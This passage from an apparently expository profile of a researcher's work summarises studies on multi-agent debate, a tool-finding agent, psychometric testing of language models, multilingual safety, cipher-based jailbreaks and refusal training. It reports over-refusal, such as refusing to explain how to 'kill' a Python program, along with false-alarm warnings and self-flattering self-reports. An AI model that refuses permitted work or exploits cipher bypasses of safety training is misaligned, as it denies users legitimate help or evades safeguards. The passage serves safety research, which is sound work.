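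Both papers also found ways to improve debate. Smit and colleagues got much better results from this method when they told the debaters to agree more often, which suggests that the problem was the original settings rather than the idea. Zhang and colleagues found that debate improved when the participants used different underlying models, which makes sense because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The dispute continued in October 2025 with the paper *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, and researchers still propose new versions of debate, such as TrueMAD in *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026). On present evidence, a majority vote is the safer default, and it is doubtful that copies of one model reason better by arguing.

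### Agents that find their own tools

By 2025, developers were training models to reason at length before answering, and the problem had partly reversed, because these models often keep checking an answer that is already right. *REA-RL* (2025), on which Jiao is second author, trains a model to reflect less on easy problems while still reflecting on hard ones. This shortened the model's output by 36% without loss of performance, though only in tests on 7-billion-parameter models. *DeepCompress* (2025) has a similar aim and uses two rewards to teach a model when to explore further and when to compress its reasoning.

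*DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), Jiao's main project since his move to Xiaohongshu, lets a reasoning model find and use outside tools whenever it needs them. Many other agents have a short, fixed list of tools or follow a set cycle of reasoning and acting. Xiaoxi Li, a researcher at Renmin University, led the project as an intern at Xiaohongshu.

DeepAgent runs on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. While reasoning, the model can write a short description of the tool it needs. The system converts the description into a vector, compares it with the vectors for every available tool's documentation and returns the closest matches. The model then writes a call with the tool's name and inputs. The system runs the call and adds the result to the text. A second language model shortens long documentation and results.

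Long tasks would eventually produce more text than the model can take in, so the model can also "fold" its memory. The second model then replaces the full history with a structured summary of the main events, the current goal and obstacles, and which tools have worked. This gives the agent a chance to abandon a bad approach.

Li, Jiao and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. Thousands of real online tools would have been slow, costly and unreliable to practise with, so another language model imitated their responses. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the method, ToolPO, compares each attempt with the average of the group. The training signal for each piece of text y is

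A(y) = A_success + M(y) · A_action

where A_success is how far the attempt's final result lies above or below the average, and A_action is the same comparison for correct tool calls and economical use of memory. M(y) is 1 if y belongs to a tool call or a memory fold and 0 otherwise. A good tool call can therefore earn credit even in an attempt that fails.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the trained agent completed on its first try. The last column gives the best result among other methods that used models of the same size.

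| Benchmark (number of tools) | Given the right tools | Had to find tools | Best rival, had to find tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (over 16,000) | 69.0 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| ToolHop (3,912) | 51.3 | 40.6 | 29.0 |
| API-Bank (73) | 75.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| TMDB (54) | 89.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 |
| Spotify (40) | 75.4 | 50.9 | 24.6 |

DeepAgent did best throughout, but finding the right tool remains a weak point. Its performance dropped least on the largest collection of tools and most on API-Bank, which has only 73. The number of tools is evidently not the main difficulty, and how well a request matches a tool's description may matter more.

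Most of the advantage seems to come from letting the model search for tools as it works. Without the special training, DeepAgent still completed 60% of the ToolBench tasks. Giving the trained agent a list of likely tools at the start, instead of letting it search for them, lowered its average over four benchmarks from 52.6% to 42.0%. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, training raised the score from 46.7% to 53.3%, and removing memory folding lowered it to 44.7%. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial agent, had already reached 67.4%.

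On the multimodal test in *OmniGAIA* (2026), the team's training method raised the open model Qwen3-Omni's score from 13.3% to only 20.8%. The main obstacles were poor tool use and long chains of reasoning.

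## What did he and his collaborators find about the psychology and safety of language models?

Jiao's earlier model, HiGRU, labelled the emotions of human speakers. From 2023, he had a senior role in a group led by Jen-tse Huang that gave language models the questionnaires psychologists use on people.

### Emotions before and after a bad situation

*Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionBench, which measures how a model's answers change after it reads about something unpleasant. The main questionnaire, PANAS, lists ten positive feelings (such as "excited") and ten negative ones (such as "upset"). The respondent rates each from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative totals each run from 10 to 50.

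The model first answers the questions with no context, which gives its default score. It is then given a situation, told to imagine being the main character, and asked the questions again. The difference between the two scores measures its reaction. The researchers shuffled the questions and averaged over at least ten runs because question order can affect a model's answers.

They took 428 situations from 18 psychology papers on what provokes anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment. One is "You cannot keep your promises to your children." For a human baseline, they collected 1,266 responses from people who went through the same steps. This baseline used at most five situations from each of 36 categories, so it covers fewer than half of the 428.

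These are the average scores, with the "after" figures calculated from the reported changes:

| Respondent | Positive, default | Positive, after | Negative, default | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.2 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 41.0 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 23.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
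| Mixtral-8x22B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 29.3 |

The models' scores mostly moved in the same direction as people's, often much further. Much of GPT-4's apparent overreaction occurs because it started with almost the happiest scores the questionnaire allows. After the bad situation, its positive score was within a point of the human one.

In one jealousy situation, a buyer learns that an acquaintance paid far less for the same item. People reported more negative feelings, while the GPT and LLaMA models' answers indicated fewer. Huang and colleagues interpret this as pleasure at someone else's good fortune, but a model trained to sound gracious would give the same answers.

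The team also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo eight scales that don't ask directly how the respondent feels. One item, for example, is about being unable to control the urge to hit someone. Only the depression score changed significantly, which the researchers interpret as the model failing to connect one situation with another. But their human subjects answered only PANAS, and some of the other scales ask about lasting habits or fears, which one irritating conversation should hardly change in a person either.

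In a last test, the researchers looked for an effect on behaviour by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to describe twenty demographic groups. The model never refused when it had read no situation beforehand, but it refused 12.5% of the time after positive situations and 29.5% after negative ones. The researchers treat a refusal as a sign of toxic content, but it could equally mean that the model had become more cautious.

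### Thirteen scales for a chatbot

PsychoBench, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Who is ChatGPT?*, covers much more than passing emotions. It has 13 scales in four groups:

- **Personality traits:** the "Big Five" (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), a second general personality test, and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.
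- **Relationships:** gender roles, job interests, beliefs about ethnic culture, and attachment to romantic partners.
- **Motivation:** confidence in one's own abilities, optimism, and attitudes to money.
- **Emotional abilities:** two scales of emotional intelligence and one of empathy.

The researchers tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all current in 2023. Each model answered every scale ten times, using only numbers.

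GPT-4 scored 39.9 out of 40 for confidence in its abilities, compared with a human average of 29.6. On a Machiavellianism scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4 scored 1.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.4. The human average of 3.8 came from 470 American psychology students, and the comparison groups for the other scales were similarly narrow.

The most revealing result may be GPT-4's score of 18 out of 21 on a "lying" scale, where people average about 7. The scale is used to detect respondents who present themselves as too good to be true, with questions such as whether all their habits are good. A psychologist would distrust the other answers of a person who scored this high. The emotional ability scales also rely on self-description, so GPT-4's high scores on them don't show that it has the abilities it claims.

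Huang and colleagues checked whether the scales were related to behaviour. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to play an ordinary person, a hero, a psychopath or a liar, then gave it the scales and a set of questions that might draw out unsafe answers. When playing the psychopath or the liar, the model scored higher on the dark traits and gave more unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that the scales were valid, but the instruction to play a psychopath could have caused both results. The test shows that the model can keep up a role, but gives little evidence about whether its scores predict its behaviour when it isn't playing one.

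### Stable answers and valid ones

The main objection to this work is that a questionnaire made for people may not measure the same thing in a model. A person who agrees that they worry a lot is summing up past experience, while a model that gives the same answer may only be producing the text its training made likely. *ActTraitBench* (2026) summarises the technical problems critics have found. Models tend to agree even with items that contradict each other, their answers don't follow the patterns that make the scales work for people, and some models answer differently when retested.

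Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) themselves addressed the last of these problems in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaMA-3.1-8B 2,500 versions each of the Big Five questionnaire, covering every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two orders of the answers.

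GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores varied less than people's, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9. About 3% of the versions gave very different results, nearly all in Arabic or Chinese with the numbered answers in descending order. The scores changed little from September 2023 to January 2024, despite an update to the model.

The comparison with people favors the model because it sets the spread of a single model's answers against the spread between different people. A closer match would be how much one person's answers vary on retesting.

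Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is not enough for validity, and that a model could answer a scale consistently while behaving inconsistently. Similarly, a job applicant could always claim to be punctual but often arrive late.

Later researchers have tested the questionnaires' validity directly, with mostly poor results. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to meet the objection about human scales by writing 300 items on things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models answered these reliably. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings averaged only 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Wordiness was a partial exception,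 at 0.40.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also studied 25 models and likewise found that self-reports could not predict concrete behaviour. One reason may be that familiar questionnaires make it obvious what they are testing, so models give the socially desirable answer, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) suggests.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a more detailed questionnaire predicted models' behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, provided that the questions and the behaviour came in the same session. In separate sessions, it no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but still predicted some other behaviours. The Big Five did far worse under the same conditions. PsychoBench is therefore best treated as a record of how models answer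 questionnaires, and GPT-4's low Machiavellianism score is poor evidence that it won't manipulate people.

### Unsafe answers in ten languages

The safety papers avoid most of this problem because they examine what models do. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety to test whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. It has 200 items for each of 14 safety issues, including insults, crime, privacy and mental health. Most items came from a Chinese safety test, after the team removed those tied to Chinese culture. The team used machine translation and two rounds of professional correction to produce versions in ten languages, 28,000 items in all.

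The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from four models of 2023 in some of these languages. LLaMA-2 did not support Bengali.

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
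| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |

Every model was safest in English. ChatGPT judged the answers after Google had translated them into English, and human checkers agreed with 88.5% of its verdicts. That agreement rate is too low to make small differences reliable, but a separate human review of 4,000 answers confirmed that English was safer.

Wang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is generally least safe in the languages with the least training data, though the pattern is loose. ChatGPT's training figures are not public, so they use GPT-3's as a stand-in. GPT-3 was trained on about 18 times as much French as Chinese, yet ChatGPT gave more unsafe answers in French. It did worst on physical safety, where a model needs common sense to recognize that an action is dangerous. Some of the gap between languages may therefore come from weaker understanding of a language rather than weaker safety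 training.

The team also tried telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the original language. The pivot prompts in Jiao's translation study also went through English. In a smaller test with four languages, the share of unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The benefit was large in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) and small in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%). The researchers do not consider the problem solved.

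In CipherChat, presented at the 2024 ICLR conference, Youliang Yuan, Jiao and others found that safety training in ordinary language did not fully carry over to text written in cipher.

### Teaching a model to refuse at any point

Yuan, Jiao and others then worked on a defence called Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which they describe in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024). Ordinary safety training pairs a harmful question with a refusal, which nearly always opens with words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". A model learns which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely at each point, so it learns to put these words at the start of a refusal.

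As a result, the model has to decide whether to refuse from the question alone, even if the harm becomes clear only later in the answer, and its training hasn't taught it to stop once it has begun to comply. In one test with 800 harmful requests, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and only twice after that.

DeRTa adds harmful answers to the training data in two ways:

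1. **Harmful prefix.** The model sees a harmful question followed by the first part of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and learns to continue with a safe answer.
2. **Reinforced transition optimisation.** The model sees the whole harmful answer and learns, at every position in it, to make "sorry" the likely next token. A harmful answer of 200 tokens thus provides 200 lessons in stopping, where the first component provides one.

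For each example, training reduces the loss

L = −log P(r | q, hₖ) − Σₜ log P(sorry | q, hₜ)

where q is the question, r the safe answer, and hₖ and hₜ the parts of the harmful answer before positions k and t. The first component chooses k at random, and the second adds up over every t. The harmful tokens serve only as context and never as the target, so the model does not learn to write them.

The next table compares the models with and without DeRTa. The baseline is ordinary safety training for the first two models and Meta's official release for the third. Attack success is the average over six kinds of attack, and usefulness is the average over tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions.

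| Model | Attack success, without | Attack success, with | Usefulness, without | Usefulness, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B | 77.1% | 12.6% | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 70.6% | 8.8% | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 34.9% | 2.2% | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The Mistral figures are averages of the paper's detailed results and differ from the 79.1% and 8.7% in its text. Either way, the improvement is large, and usefulness falls little or not at all.

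The second component accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. On LLaMA-3-70B, the harmful prefix alone lowered average attack success from 70.6% to 47.3%, while training "sorry" at every position lowered it to 14.6%. The second component is also more original, since Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed something close to the harmful prefix at about the same time.

A late refusal is little use if the model has already given dangerous information, so the researchers checked when it stopped. It almost always stopped before giving any harmful steps. Although they trained it only in English, it also remained safe on crime-related questions from XSafety in four other languages.

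The training had one serious side effect that the usefulness scores don't reflect. LLaMA-3-70B's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0% on harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python program. Adding 200 such questions to the training data cut the rate to 18.0%, but attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Those 200 examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so the fix might work less well on other kinds of harmless questions. The researchers also tested only single exchanges, though attackers can spread a request over a long conversation.

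### Warning without being asked

A model that refuses every harmful request can still fail to warn a user who is about to get hurt. In *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give such warnings, using PaSBench, a set of 416 scenarios about the home, outdoor activities, sport, food and emergencies. Of these, 288 are written logs of what a person is doing and where, and 128 are sequences of one to four images. The researchers took the dangers, such as eating wild mushrooms and leaving a heater on, mainly from Chinese safety books and government websites. AI models generated the logs and images, and human annotators checked them.

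The model receives a general instruction to act as a reminder assistant, but no question. The researchers ran each of 36 models 16 times per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, identified the danger in 71% of attempts with images and 64% with text. It identified only 55% of the image dangers and 45% of the text dangers in every one of the 16 attempts. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, identified the danger in 20% of attempts with text.

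Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main cause of failure is unstable proactive reasoning, meaning that models can notice a danger unprompted but don't do so dependably. They give three pieces of evidence:

- The models they checked knew more than 80% of the underlying safety facts when asked about them directly.
- When the researchers returned to failed cases, stated the relevant safety rule and asked whether anyone was breaking it, the two models they tested usually found the problem (68% to 93% of the time).
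- GPT-4.1 nano recognised 87.5% of the image dangers at least once in 32 attempts.

The first point is convincing, but the other two are weaker. Stating the rule tells the model what to look for, which is most of the task, and 32 attempts give it many chances to guess correctly by luck. Longer reasoning does not obviously fix the problem either, as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did notably worse than several models without reasoning training.

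A bigger weakness is that every scenario contains a danger, so PaSBench can't penalise a model that warns all the time. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *PaSBench-Video*, a successor that Yuan worked on but Jiao did not. It has 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. In the strictest test, the first warning must name the right danger and come after its first visible sign but at least a second before the accident.

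None of the 13 models scored above 20.0%, and those that caught more dangers also raised more false alarms. The models did better on home scenes, where danger tends to look unusual, than on road scenes, where the seconds before a crash look much like ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues think the models respond to activity in a scene without working out whether it will lead to harm.

*PASTABench* (2026) tested whether models step in at the right moment as an agent carries out a task, and found a similar problem. The best of 16 models did so in 40.74% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B, the model behind DeepAgent, interrupted too early more than 60% of the time, so some of Gemini's success on PaSBench may come from a general tendency to warn. Many models also seemed to react to alarming words. When the researchers toned down the wording, the openly available models largely lost their ability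 to spot danger.
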